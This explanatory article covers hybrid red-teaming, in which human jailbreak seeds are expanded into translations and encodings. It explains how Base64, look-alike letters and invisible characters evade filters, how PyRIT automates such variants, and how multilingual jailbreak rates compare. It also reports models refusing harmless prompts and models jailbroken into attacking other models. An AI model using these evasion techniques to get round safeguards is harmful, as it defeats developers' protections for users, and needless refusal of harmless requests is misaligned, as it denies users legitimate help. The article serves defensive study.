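# Human-written jailbreaks expanded by models into other languages and encodings

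## How one jailbreak becomes many, and what is meant to stop it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that continue text. Their developers train them further to follow instructions and to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Companies and outside researchers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, which means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or the public to find its weaknesses. In hybrid red-teaming, a person finds a prompt that works, and a model or a program turns it into many versions in other languages, writing systems and encodings.

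The seed jailbreak, or seed, is the prompt a person writes. A variant keeps the seed's meaning but changes its language, script, encoding or wording.

A seed works mostly because of a human idea about how to persuade a model. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack an Italian-language model, which produced 1,364 conversations with about three adversarial prompts in each. The researchers sorted these techniques, along with those in earlier papers, into seven families. Most of the families concern the argument or the set-up, such as giving the model a role to play, claiming administrator rights or invoking a false authority. The encoding and obfuscation family concerns the surface of the text, and a machine can apply it to a seed from any of the others.

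Translating or rewording a seed takes a model or a translation service. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 English instructions into twelve languages, at two cents per thousand characters. Most encodings need only a few lines of code and no model, but models can also devise them. When Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked models to invent a disguise for a request, Anthropic's Claude suggested Base64 (a standard way of writing data in 64 plain characters), and OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested Spanish with digits in place of letters.

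### The two layers

In refusal training, developers train the model itself on harmful requests so that it learns to decline them. During a chat, the model receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, and any refusal is part of the text it writes.

A filter (many papers call it a guard or guardrail) is a separate classifier that reads the prompt, the reply or both and can block them. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the full setup as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. The inner filter checks the prompt, the model answers, and the outer filter checks the answer. They count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes both filters and the reply is harmful. One automated attack drew harmful replies from the open model Mistral 7B in 99% of attempts, but OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard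 each blocked every attempt.

A filter that sees only a model's reply can miss harmful content if the user and model have agreed on code words. If they agree to call an umbrella "the cello", for example, nothing in a reply about opening the cello in the rain shows that it is about an umbrella. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that red-teamers had used such substitutions against an earlier pair of filters at Anthropic, one of which checked prompts while the other checked replies in isolation. The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model produces it, alongside the prompt. Red-teamers found 13 serious holes in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. Two is too few for a reliable rate, but we would expect a lower rate from a filter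 that reads the reply with the prompt.

### A filter that blocks "umbrella"

A toy filter has one rule, which blocks every prompt that contains the word "umbrella". Each variant below keeps the meaning and gets past the rule.

| Change | The text | What makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | paraguas | a translation model |
| Swahili | mwavuli | a translation model |
| Base64 | `dW1icmVsbGE=` | code |
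| HTML numeric entities | `&#117;&#109;&#98;&#114;&#101;&#108;&#108;&#97;` | code |
| Look-alike letters | umbrеllа | code, which swaps in the Cyrillic е and а |
| Invisible characters | u·m·b·r·e·l·l·a | code (each dot stands here for a character of zero width) |

Base64 takes three bytes at a time, which in English text means three letters. It splits their 24 binary digits into four groups of six and writes one character for each group. In "umbrella", "umb" becomes `dW1i`, "rel" becomes `cmVs`, and the leftover "la" becomes `bGE` with an equals sign as padding.

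HTML entities are codes that represent characters in a web page's source text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts, gives "u" the number 117, so a browser displays `&#117;` as "u". An eight-letter word written this way can take 46 characters of source text, but a reader of the page sees the ordinary word.

Look-alike characters also exploit the numbers that computers assign to characters. The Latin "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is number 1072, so a program that compares numbers finds no match, even though the two look the same on most screens. Invisible characters take up no width, so inserting them between the letters of a word breaks the sequence of numbers while the word still looks normal.

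The obvious repair is to extend the list. Add `dW1icmVsbGE` to the banned strings and the filter catches the Base64 row of the table. It also catches "my umbrella", which comes out as `bXkgdW1icmVsbGE=`. It misses these two:

- "the umbrella" becomes `dGhlIHVtYnJlbGxh`
- "your umbrella" becomes `eW91ciB1bWJyZWxsYQ==`

This happens because Base64 encodes input in groups of three bytes. InQuest's *Base64 Encoded Regular Expressions for Fun and Profit* explains that each group becomes four bytes of output, so the encoding of a byte depends on its position in its group. "My" and a space fill one group, so "umbrella" starts a new one. "The" and a space take four bytes, which shifts "umbrella" by one place and changes every character that encodes it. "Your" and a space shift it by two.

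People who hunt for malicious software met this problem long ago. They use a tool called YARA to search files for known patterns. According to VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, part of YARA's official documentation, searching for a phrase in Base64 means searching for three strings, one for each position the phrase can start at within Base64's three-byte groups. For "umbrella" the strings are `dW1icmVsbG`, `VtYnJlbGxh` and `1bWJyZWxsY`. This works for one word in lower case, but a capital U changes the first string to `VW1icmVsbG`, and a different 64-character alphabet changes all three. According to wxsBSD's *Base64 modifier in YARA* (2019), the person searching can supply such an alphabet, but that helps only if they know which one was used. Disguises can also be combined, for example by encoding "mwavuli", the Swahili word for "umbrella". The list of search strings therefore has to cover every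 combination of word, language, encoding and position, while an attacker needs only one that is missing.

### Why trained filters miss variants too

Real filters are mostly trained classifiers, and many of them are language models themselves. They learn from examples and do not need to match an exact word. They can still miss a variant because of how they process text, what they were trained on, or how large they are.

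Before a language model processes text, a component called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one or two tokens. If the word contains Cyrillic letters or invisible characters, it no longer matches its usual entry, and the tokeniser splits it into fragments that seldom appeared in that order in the classifier's training data. Look-alike letters can also increase the number of tokens without adding characters. For example, "umbrella" written with them still has eight characters but takes more tokens.

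Another problem is the shortage of training data in most languages. In 2023 Yong and colleagues observed that safety training concentrated on English, and that the datasets for detecting toxic or biased text covered a few widely used languages such as Arabic, Italian and Chinese. Two years later Giarrusso and colleagues found that conversations labelled by attack technique, which are used to train jailbreak detectors, were scarce or missing for most languages. A filter trained on harmful requests almost entirely in English can detect them in Swahili only to the extent that its training carries over. Filters trained on many languages may not have this weakness, so the gap varies between products.

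Size also limits what filters catch. Operators run filters on every message, so they want filters that are cheap to run. *GuardNet* (2026), a paper on small detection networks, reports that a common class of filter has 67 to 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), thousands of times fewer than the largest models have. These filters are accurate on text like their training data. But many can inspect only 512 tokens at once, and one of them, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, missed every attack in a test that scattered an instruction across a long prompt. Even a company that can afford a large filter may put a small one in front. In one version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues used a lightweight classifier to screen everything and sent only what it flagged, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger one. They set the first classifier's threshold low so that it would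 rarely miss an attack, because a variant it missed would never reach the larger one.

Wei and colleagues gave the general condition a name, mismatched generalisation: the model's abilities reach inputs that its safety training did not cover. A model picks up Base64 from the enormous body of text on which it is first trained. Its safety training is much narrower and probably contains few harmful requests in Base64, so the model follows the encoded request and never learned to refuse it. (Their other cause of jailbreaks, competing objectives, means that a prompt sets the model's training to be safe against its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, in such a way that safety loses.)

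A Base64 jailbreak works only if the model can read Base64. The researchers sent two OpenAI models 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for replies in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its replies were labelled unclear. It was safer than GPT-4 only for that reason. GPT-4 could read the requests and gave an on-topic answer to 34% of them. The researchers argued from this for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it.

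The gap can close for any one encoding. When Yong and colleagues tried a Base64 attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it worked on one of 520 requests. The two test sets differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protection against attacks that were already public. Such a fix covers only the encodings the developer thought of, and Wei and colleagues expected larger models to learn to read more and more encodings.

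*Unread or Unenforced* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates two filter failures that look the same from outside. A filter may fail to recover the meaning of an encoded text, or it may recover the meaning and return "safe" anyway. More training on verdicts can help with the second failure but not the first. The paper tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 (eight billion parameters) and WildGuard (seven billion), on 19 encodings. The general-purpose model on which Llama Guard 3 is built could not decode 12 of them at all, and WildGuard's could not decode 14. Neither filter blocked more than 2% of harmful prompts in any genuine cipher.

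The researchers fitted a simple detector to the filters' internal activations, the numbers a network computes before it gives a verdict. When invisible characters separated the letters, only about 8% of cases for Llama Guard 3 and 7% for WildGuard were ones where the harmful content was detectable in the activations and the filter still passed the prompt. A standard significance test had suggested that the detector worked on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3, but 3 remained after the researchers controlled for text length and for the detector recognising prompts it had already seen. They make no claim either way about what the filters represent for the ciphers.

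Developers build systems that decode every input before filtering it. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach using models that accept pictures as well as text. A filter that receives only text blocked none of the harmful requests drawn inside an image. Once a model had transcribed the image, the same kind of filter blocked 67 to 90%. Transcription also made filters block more harmless prompts (false positives), by widely varying amounts. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the harmful images and 9 points more of the harmless ones, while WildGuard blocked 84 and 69 points more, respectively. Most of the five filters did worse on requests wrapped in program code than on plain ones. Restating the code as prose did not help, because the restatement often lost the signal that the filter would have used.

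### Three things that go by the name of success

Researchers mostly report the results of these contests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Each study uses its own definition of success, and these definitions cover at least three different events.

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to discuss umbrellas and has put the toy filter in front of it. Someone asks in Base64 how to fold one. The filter finds no banned word and lets the prompt through, which is a missed detection. The model decodes the question and answers it instead of declining, which is a non-refusal. But its instructions for folding an umbrella don't work, so the attempt has failed in the sense that matters most for real harm.

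Filters are usually measured by their evasion rate, the share of harmful prompts or exchanges they fail to block. This rate can be much higher than the share of attempts that produce a harmful reply. Xin and colleagues tested an attack on Llama 3.1 8B that hides an encrypted request inside a programming task. OpenAI's moderation service flagged neither the prompt nor the reply in 76% of attempts, while an automated judge found a harmful reply in 38%.

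Wei and colleagues counted non-refusals and deliberately did not score the quality of the answers. They labelled each outcome by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. Yong and colleagues used the same scheme with the labels REJECT, BYPASS and UNCLEAR, and their attack success rate is the percentage of outcomes labelled BYPASS. The unclear category matters especially for rare languages, where a model may produce nonsense or translate the request into English.

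The usefulness of a jailbroken reply is harder to measure, and studies that try to measure it report lower success rates. In Anthropic's tests, a reply counts as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a checklist as the reply of a model without safeguards. Disguising a question can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 very difficult but harmless science questions, and it got 74.2% right. When they wrapped the questions in each of two jailbreaks that had beaten the older filters, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

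A model can have a high refusal rate without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests written in look-alike letters to four open models of seven to eight billion parameters, and all four refused more than 90% of them. When the requests were harmless but written in the same letters, Llama 3.1 8B still refused 99%, the same rate as for the harmful ones, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 30%. The two models look about equally safe if only the harmful requests are counted, although Llama was not telling the two kinds apart. None of the four models could read Base64, so a low attack success rate for Base64 on such a model is little evidence of safety.

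The last choice in calculating any such success rate is whether to count each variant separately or to count a request as successful if any variant worked. For expanded jailbreaks, this changes the result more than almost anything else. If twenty independent variants each had a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Real variants are not independent, because a filter that misses one often misses similar ones, but the effect still appears in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven disguises on two picture-reading models, each protected by the best single filter for that model. The average disguise worked 17 to 20% of the time, but at least one of the eleven worked for 66% of the harmful requests on one model and 82% on the other.

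## Microsoft's PyRIT: a production tool for expanding seed prompts

PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Tool, is an open-source toolkit that Microsoft's AI red team built for its own work. It turns seeds into variants, sends them to an AI system and scores the replies. It began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, and Microsoft released it on 22 February 2024. The team wanted automation partly because a generative system can give different replies to the same prompt, so testers must repeat their attempts. The systems also vary widely, from chat windows to applications that handle images and sound.

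The toolkit has grown since. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page in the Python Package Index lists the current release as 1.2.1, which includes a command-line scanner, a browser interface called CoPyRIT and a programming framework. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. Microsoft's documentation of the converters, the components that turn a prompt into a variant, shows output from May 2026, so the current release may have a few more or fewer converters.

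### One seed, from dataset to log

A test starts with a dataset of seeds that a person writes or picks from existing collections. The first release included well-known public jailbreaks. The documentation uses a harmless seed, "tell me how to cut down a tree".

The seed then goes through one or more converters. Microsoft's *Converters* lists 82 of them, 63 of which turn text into other text. The rest produce or alter images, sound, video and documents. Microsoft divides the text converters into those that call a language model and those that don't.

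A converter that doesn't call a model applies a rule in code. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns the tree request into "gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr". Such converters take almost no computing power, and most give the same output every time. A few make random choices. One swaps characters inside a randomly chosen fifth of the words by default, so two runs on the same seed can give different variants. Microsoft also includes a converter that imitates a dialect by replacing words with colloquial ones from its Singaporean, Filipino or Indian list.

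To translate a prompt, reword it or change its tone, the tester has to supply a helper model in addition to the model under test. Microsoft's examples use GPT-4o. The helper model's output can vary between runs, and because it has also had refusal training, it may refuse to translate a harmful seed or may soften it. A tester who doesn't read the target language won't notice the softening.

PyRIT covers most of the disguises that got "umbrella" past the toy filter:

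| Change | Converter in the May 2026 list | Calls a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Swahili | TranslationConverter | yes |
| Rewording | VariationConverter | yes |
| Base64 | Base64Converter | no |
| Look-alike letters | UnicodeConfusableConverter | no |
| Invisible characters | ZeroWidthConverter | no |
| HTML entities | none | |

The list has no converter for HTML entities. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios*, a ready-made test modelled on an open-source scanner called garak, covers 17 encodings but also omits HTML entities. A tester can add a converter in a few lines of code, but has to think of it first. Someone who runs everything PyRIT offers and finds no holes still doesn't know whether a jailbreak encoded in HTML entities would work.

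Testers can stack converters so that each works on the previous one's output, and the order matters. In Microsoft's example, a model first rewords the tree request as a question about felling a tree, and a rule then puts dashes between the letters, so the result begins "C-a-n y-o-u". In the opposite order, the model would have to reword a string of dashed letters. Similarly, translating "umbrella" into Spanish gives "paraguas", which Base64 then turns into `cGFyYWd1YXM=`. If Base64 comes first, the translator receives `dW1icmVsbGE=`, which isn't a word in any language, and may return it unchanged.

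A converter can also work on part of a prompt. Microsoft's *Selectively Converting* explains that the tester can put special brackets around the text to convert, or write a rule that selects words by pattern or position. With brackets around one word and the Base64 converter, "How do I fold an ⟪umbrella⟫?" becomes "How do I fold an dW1icmVsbGE=?". The tree request has eight words, so a single encoding gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 variants with at least one word encoded.

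Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Converter*, part of the older documentation, describes a component that shows the tester each prompt before it goes out and lets them send it as is, edit it or run it through another converter. The component is missing from the May 2026 list, although the introduction to the reference pages still mentions human review as a category. Testers can now also use the browser interface to explore a system interactively and review the results.

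PyRIT then sends the prompt to the target, which can be a model from any of the large providers, a web service or a complete application that PyRIT operates through a browser. The simplest attack sends one prompt. In a multi-turn attack, PyRIT scores each reply and uses the score to write the next message, until the attack reaches the tester's goal.

Scoring is optional, but the result is of little use without it. The tree example ends with the verdict "undetermined" because nobody had configured a scorer. A scorer can be a conventional classifier, a language model acting as judge, or Microsoft's own content filter.

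Each scorer also defines success in its own way. In the garak-style test, an attempt succeeds if the model decodes the hidden text and repeats it. Microsoft's documentation shows a run against GPT-4o in which a single seed, a slur, became 20 Base64 prompts. The 20 probably differ in how they ask the model to decode the text, since PyRIT has a converter that wraps encoded text in such requests. The reported success rate was 90%. But GPT-4o also repeated the slur when the prompt contained it in plain text, so the encoding didn't bypass any safeguard that would otherwise have blocked the slur.

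PyRIT stores every exchange in a log called memory, which keeps the original text next to the converted text. A tester can therefore trace a harmful reply back to its seed and count results by variant or by seed.

### From 20 seeds to 5,580 prompts

Suppose a tester translates 20 English seeds into 30 other languages. Including the originals, that makes 20 × 31 = 620 plain texts. Putting each one into 8 encodings adds 620 × 8 = 4,960 prompts, for a total of 5,580.

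Testing the prompts costs more than producing them. The encodings are done in code, so only the 600 translations need a model or a translation service. Translating seeds of 1,000 characters each would cost 12 dollars at the price Yong and colleagues reported in 2023, two cents per thousand characters. In testing, each prompt needs one call to the target and usually one to a judge, which makes 11,160 calls, or 55,800 if the tester sends every prompt five times because replies vary. Encodings also lengthen the text. The 30-character tree request becomes 40 characters in Base64 and 509 in PyRIT's binary converter at its default setting.

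Some of the 5,580 prompts will be duplicates. ROT13 changes only the 26 letters of the Latin alphabet, so it leaves a Thai sentence unchanged. If 10 of the 30 languages use other scripts, and 2 of the 8 encodings affect only Latin letters, then 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 prompts are identical to plain ones already in the set. A success rate that includes them counts each of those plain prompts three times. Short sentences can also come out the same when translated into closely related languages, such as Malay and Indonesian. Other combinations fail. PyRIT's binary converter, which can write each character in 8, 16 or 32 binary digits, stops with an error if the chosen number is too small, as 8 is for Thai.

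Even after the tester removes identical prompts, the variants of one seed share one idea, so their results tend to be similar. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per household and ρ measures how alike their answers are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (identical). Here each seed has 31 × 9 = 279 variants. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 56.6, and the 5,580 prompts carry about as much information as 99 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they carry as much as 20. Nobody knows ρ before the test, but the tester can estimate it from the log. A tester who wants to know how many human ideas get past a system therefore needs more seeds. Extra languages can't make up for having too few, though they do show where the protection has gaps.

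Scoring errors matter more as the prompt set grows, because people can no longer read every reply. In Talk Python's interview *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, members of Microsoft's red team said they combine several scorers and send ambiguous cases to people. The show's summary gives the example of an automatic judge that is 80% accurate.

Whether the judge is accurate enough depends on how often attacks succeed. If 2% of the 5,580 attempts succeed, or about 112, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both successes and failures correctly flags 89 of them. It also wrongly flags 1,094 of the 5,468 failures. The reported success rate is then 21%, and only about one in 13 flagged replies is a real success. Reading all 1,183 flagged replies at a minute each would take a person about 20 hours.

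If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a formula recovers the true success rate p from the reported rate q:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here s is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly, and c is the share of failures that it labels correctly. With q at 21.2% and both s and c at 80%, p is 2%. When successes are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in c. If c were really 81%, the same reported rate would mean a true rate of 3.6%, nearly double. The judge's accuracy probably also differs between languages, so a tester who measures it in English and applies it to Zulu may mistake a weakness of the judge for a weakness of the target, or the other way round.

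### Did the meaning survive?

A variant tests the target's safeguards only if it preserves the original request. For most encodings this is easy to check, because code can reverse the encoding and compare the result with the original text. But some converters are not reversible. One of PyRIT's keeps only the first letter of each word, so the tree request becomes "t m h t c d a t", and no model could reliably work out the original request from that.

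The usual check for translations is back-translation. A translation system, preferably a different one, translates the variant back into English, and a person or a program compares it with the seed. The example above would need 600 back-translations, since the encoded versions have the same meaning as the plain ones. In an example from PyRIT's documentation, one converter translates "What is the capital of France?" into French, the target answers in French, and a second converter translates the answer into English. This helps a tester who reads only English to follow the reply, but it doesn't check the translated prompt, and translation can make a garbled reply read more sensibly than the original.

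Back-translation catches a sentence that lost its "not" or changed its subject, but it misses errors that cancel out on the way back. For example, a poor Spanish translation of the seed "How do I oil a spring?", about a metal coil, might use "primavera", which means the season. "Primavera" translates back to "spring", so the English matches the seed. Only someone who knows Spanish would see that the variant makes no sense, which is why some projects pay speakers to correct the machine's version.

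A bad back-translation also doesn't prove that a variant is bad, because the error may have occurred in translating it back. Translation is weakest for low-resource languages, so a tester who drops every variant that comes back wrong will drop some good ones in those languages. They would then have the fewest surviving variants, even though they are the languages in which the target most needs testing.

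### Microsoft's own figures

The best-known claim about PyRIT comes from Microsoft's announcement of February 2024. In one exercise on a Copilot, the company's AI assistant, the team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies "in the matter of hours instead of weeks". The announcement doesn't include the accuracy of the scoring or the time people spent checking it, and the arithmetic above suggests that checking could take up much of the time saved. The claim is plausible for writing and sending the prompts, the steps where PyRIT does the most. Microsoft also wrote that the tool does not replace manual red-teaming, which is often needed to find blind spots, and that it points to areas a person should then explore.

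In 2024 the team also reported using PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including tests of Copilots and the Phi-3 models. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's count, as of October 2024, of more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The team can't have used the tool in more operations than it carried out, so one of the counts probably refers to products, or the two define an operation differently. No outside body has checked either count.

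The evidence that people use PyRIT is stronger than the evidence that it saves them weeks. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (April 2025) announced a public preview that built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for developing AI applications. Rubinlake counted about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, but that figure includes automated installations, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the tool.

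### Designs in which the model does more

In PyRIT's basic workflow, a person supplies the idea and converters change its form, such as its language or encoding. In two research projects, the model did more of the work.

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) drew on jailbreaks that ordinary users had invented on their own. They used language models to search logs of real chatbot conversations for the tactics people had tried, and grouped these into 5,700 clusters. A model then received a plain harmful request with several of the tactics and wrote a new prompt that combined them. The system discarded prompts that had drifted from the request or were no longer harmful, much as back-translation is used to check that a translation has kept its meaning. The researchers reported up to 4.6 times more diverse and successful attacks than earlier methods, a figure that reflects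 the best comparison, not the typical one. They also used the method to build a set of 262,000 prompts and replies for safety training.

WildTeaming can produce combinations that no single user tried, but it builds them from ideas users had already come up with when the logs were recorded. It varies a jailbreak's argument but mostly leaves its language and encoding unchanged. A tester could therefore use WildTeaming's output as seeds for PyRIT to vary those too, though judging the results would cost correspondingly more.

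In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) had a human red-teamer jailbreak a model to make it willing to red-team other models, or another copy of itself. The researchers gave this attacker strategies of the kind human red-teamers use. It carried one out in conversation with the target, reviewed what had gone wrong and tried again, taking earlier failures into account. As attackers against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 93% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 91%. These figures are not comparable with the success rate of a single prompt, because the attacker could learn from failed attempts. They do show that one successful human jailbreak of the attacker could replace a great many separate ones.

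Both projects used models that developers have since replaced, and newer tools leave still more decisions to models. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a tool whose users state a goal in ordinary language. An agent (a model that plans and carries out steps by itself) then chooses the attacks and converters, runs them and writes the report. Its makers contrast this with PyRIT, where users configure the tests themselves. They have a product to promote, and in their subtitle, "From Weeks to Hours", they claim the same time saving that Microsoft had claimed for PyRIT two years earlier.

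Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further in *RedDarwin* by letting an agent revise and combine the attack methods themselves. In their original form, the 47 published methods they started with succeeded in an average of 18.8% of attempts against four recent models. After the agent's revisions, the average was 47.3%. The revised methods were tuned on the same requests and models used to test them, but the gain held up on 50 new requests, where eleven of the best new methods averaged 76.3%, compared with 38.5% for the five best originals. An old jailbreak that has stopped working may therefore still be a useful seed.

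Some recent work still involves people. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), people write personas, which describe who might be attacking the system, and a model rewrites prompts from each persona's point of view. The researchers reported higher success rates than their baselines with no loss of variety, and they tried the interface with 11 industry practitioners. That is enough people to learn whether such a tool is usable, but too few to establish whether it helps them find more problems than they would without it.

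## Translated requests, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the models of 2026

A translated request can get past a model's refusal training without any persuasive framing. In 2023, GPT-4 answered harmful requests in Zulu that it refused in English. Later tests give mixed results on how much of that weakness remains. Some models still refuse far less in other languages, some show almost no gap, and a few are weakest in English.

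### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues translated 520 instructions from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. They sent each translation to GPT-4 with no jailbreak prompt and translated the reply back into English for people to label. A reply counted as a bypass if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or offered at least one step towards it.

In English, GPT-4 gave such replies to five of the 520 requests, or 0.96%. Among the eight other languages with a fair amount of training text, Bengali had the highest rate, at 13.27%. The rates were much higher in the four low-resource languages. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

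| Language | Harmful reply | Refusal | Unclear | Harmful share of the clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% | 86% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% | 47% |

The attack success rate was lower in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic, even though GPT-4 refused only 24 of the Hmong requests, compared with 235 of the Scots Gaelic ones. Most of its Hmong replies were unclear. In the low-resource languages, it repeated phrases, explained a sensitive word without giving any help, or took "script", meaning a piece of code, for the script of a play. A model with better Hmong and no extra safety training might therefore have given more harmful replies, though nobody can say how many of the unclear replies would have been harmful.

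An attacker doesn't have to pick one language. Yong and colleagues also counted a request as broken if it got through in any of the four, and this combined rate was 79.04%. If success in one language had nothing to do with success in another, the chance that a request failed in all four would be

(1 − 0.5308) × (1 − 0.4308) × (1 − 0.2885) × (1 − 0.1596) ≈ 0.16

and the combined rate would be about 84%. That leaves 83 requests that no language gets through, but the real number was 109. Failures therefore partly coincide, because some requests met a refusal or an unclear reply in every language.

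The overlap is fairly small, though. If every success in the other three languages had fallen on a request that already worked in Zulu, the combined rate would have been 53%. The observed rate of 79% is much closer to what independence predicts, so trying another language was close to making an independent attempt. The overlap was larger in Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew, where independence predicts a combined rate of 29% and the observed rate was 22%. Perhaps the few requests that succeed in languages where refusals mostly work are borderline ones that are hard to refuse in any language.

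The 79% success rate is for someone with four tries, but a single try in one of the four languages succeeded 35% of the time on average. A popular English jailbreak prompt that cast the model as an amoral adviser worked 56% of the time and drew more detailed replies than the translated requests did.

In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, distinguished two ways this can happen. A user writing in their own language may get past the safeguards without meaning to, or an attacker may combine a translated request with a malicious instruction, which is close to hybrid red-teaming. In the second case, ChatGPT gave unsafe output 80.92% of the time and GPT-4 40.71%. The paper's test set, MultiJail, has 315 prompts in each of ten languages. Later researchers have reused it widely, so its faults matter too.

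### How much of the gap remains

By the following year, plain translation was already less effective against OpenAI's models. In tests for *Multilingual Blending* (2024), GPT-4o answered none of the malicious questions in English and at most 5.83% in any other single language. The highest single-language rate for GPT-3.5 was 15.84%, in Irish. Prompts that mixed several languages succeeded much more often, at rates of 67% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4o, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) repeated the single-message test and concludes that translation alone is no longer enough.

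*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested 75 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. None of the English replies were unsafe, but 35 of the 375 replies in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were, or 9.3%. The paper compares this with the 79% of 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training account for the difference. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the 79% counts a request as broken if any language broke it, while the 9.3% is an average over single tries. The comparable 2023 figure is 35%. If the Llama test had also counted a request as broken when any of the five languages broke it, the rate would be somewhere between 11% and 47%, depending on how many requests were broken in more than one language. The two tests also used different models and different requests.

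Other models still show large gaps. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated requests broke the open models Olmo, Gemma and two versions of Apertus 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly lower in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English, but the researchers warn that a lower rate indicates safety only if the model understood the prompt.

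One bad model can also make a language look less safe on average, even if the typical model is no worse in that language. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests models that can operate software tools, where the harm is an action the model takes. With one kind of prompt, Llama 3.1 8B took a harmful action in 1.23% of completed English requests and 40.22% of completed Hindi ones. *Lumen-bench* therefore compared each model with itself across languages, and the gap remained only for some languages and prompts.

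A model may also treat harmless requests differently in other languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models on safe and unsafe prompts in English and eleven other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. As with the look-alike letters, only tests with harmless prompts reveal Qwen's problem, which affects ordinary users who don't write in English.

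### Counting only what a model refused in English

The widest comparison covers ten models and 79 languages. Welo Data ran 210,000 combinations of model and prompt, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer Across Languages*. That is about 266 prompts per model in each language. In *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), the company wrote that harmful prompts refused in English can often get through in translation. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

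To test that claim, a researcher can count bypasses over all prompts or only over the prompts that each model refused in English, and the choice can change which of two models looks worse.

For example, suppose two models have been trained never to discuss umbrellas, and a tester asks each of them 100 questions about umbrellas in English and in Zulu.

| | Answers in English | Answers in Zulu | New answers in Zulu | Rate over all 100 | Rate over questions refused in English |
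|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 24 | 19 | 24% | 19 of 95, or 20% |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 4 | 40% | 4 of 60, or 7% |

Model B is worse over all 100 questions, and this rate better measures how safe a Zulu speaker would find each model. Model A is worse if we count only the questions each model refused in English, because most of B's failures happened in English and are no longer counted. This second rate better measures what translation adds. A tester could also keep only the questions that both models refused in English. Both models would then face the same questions, but these would tend to be the easiest to refuse.

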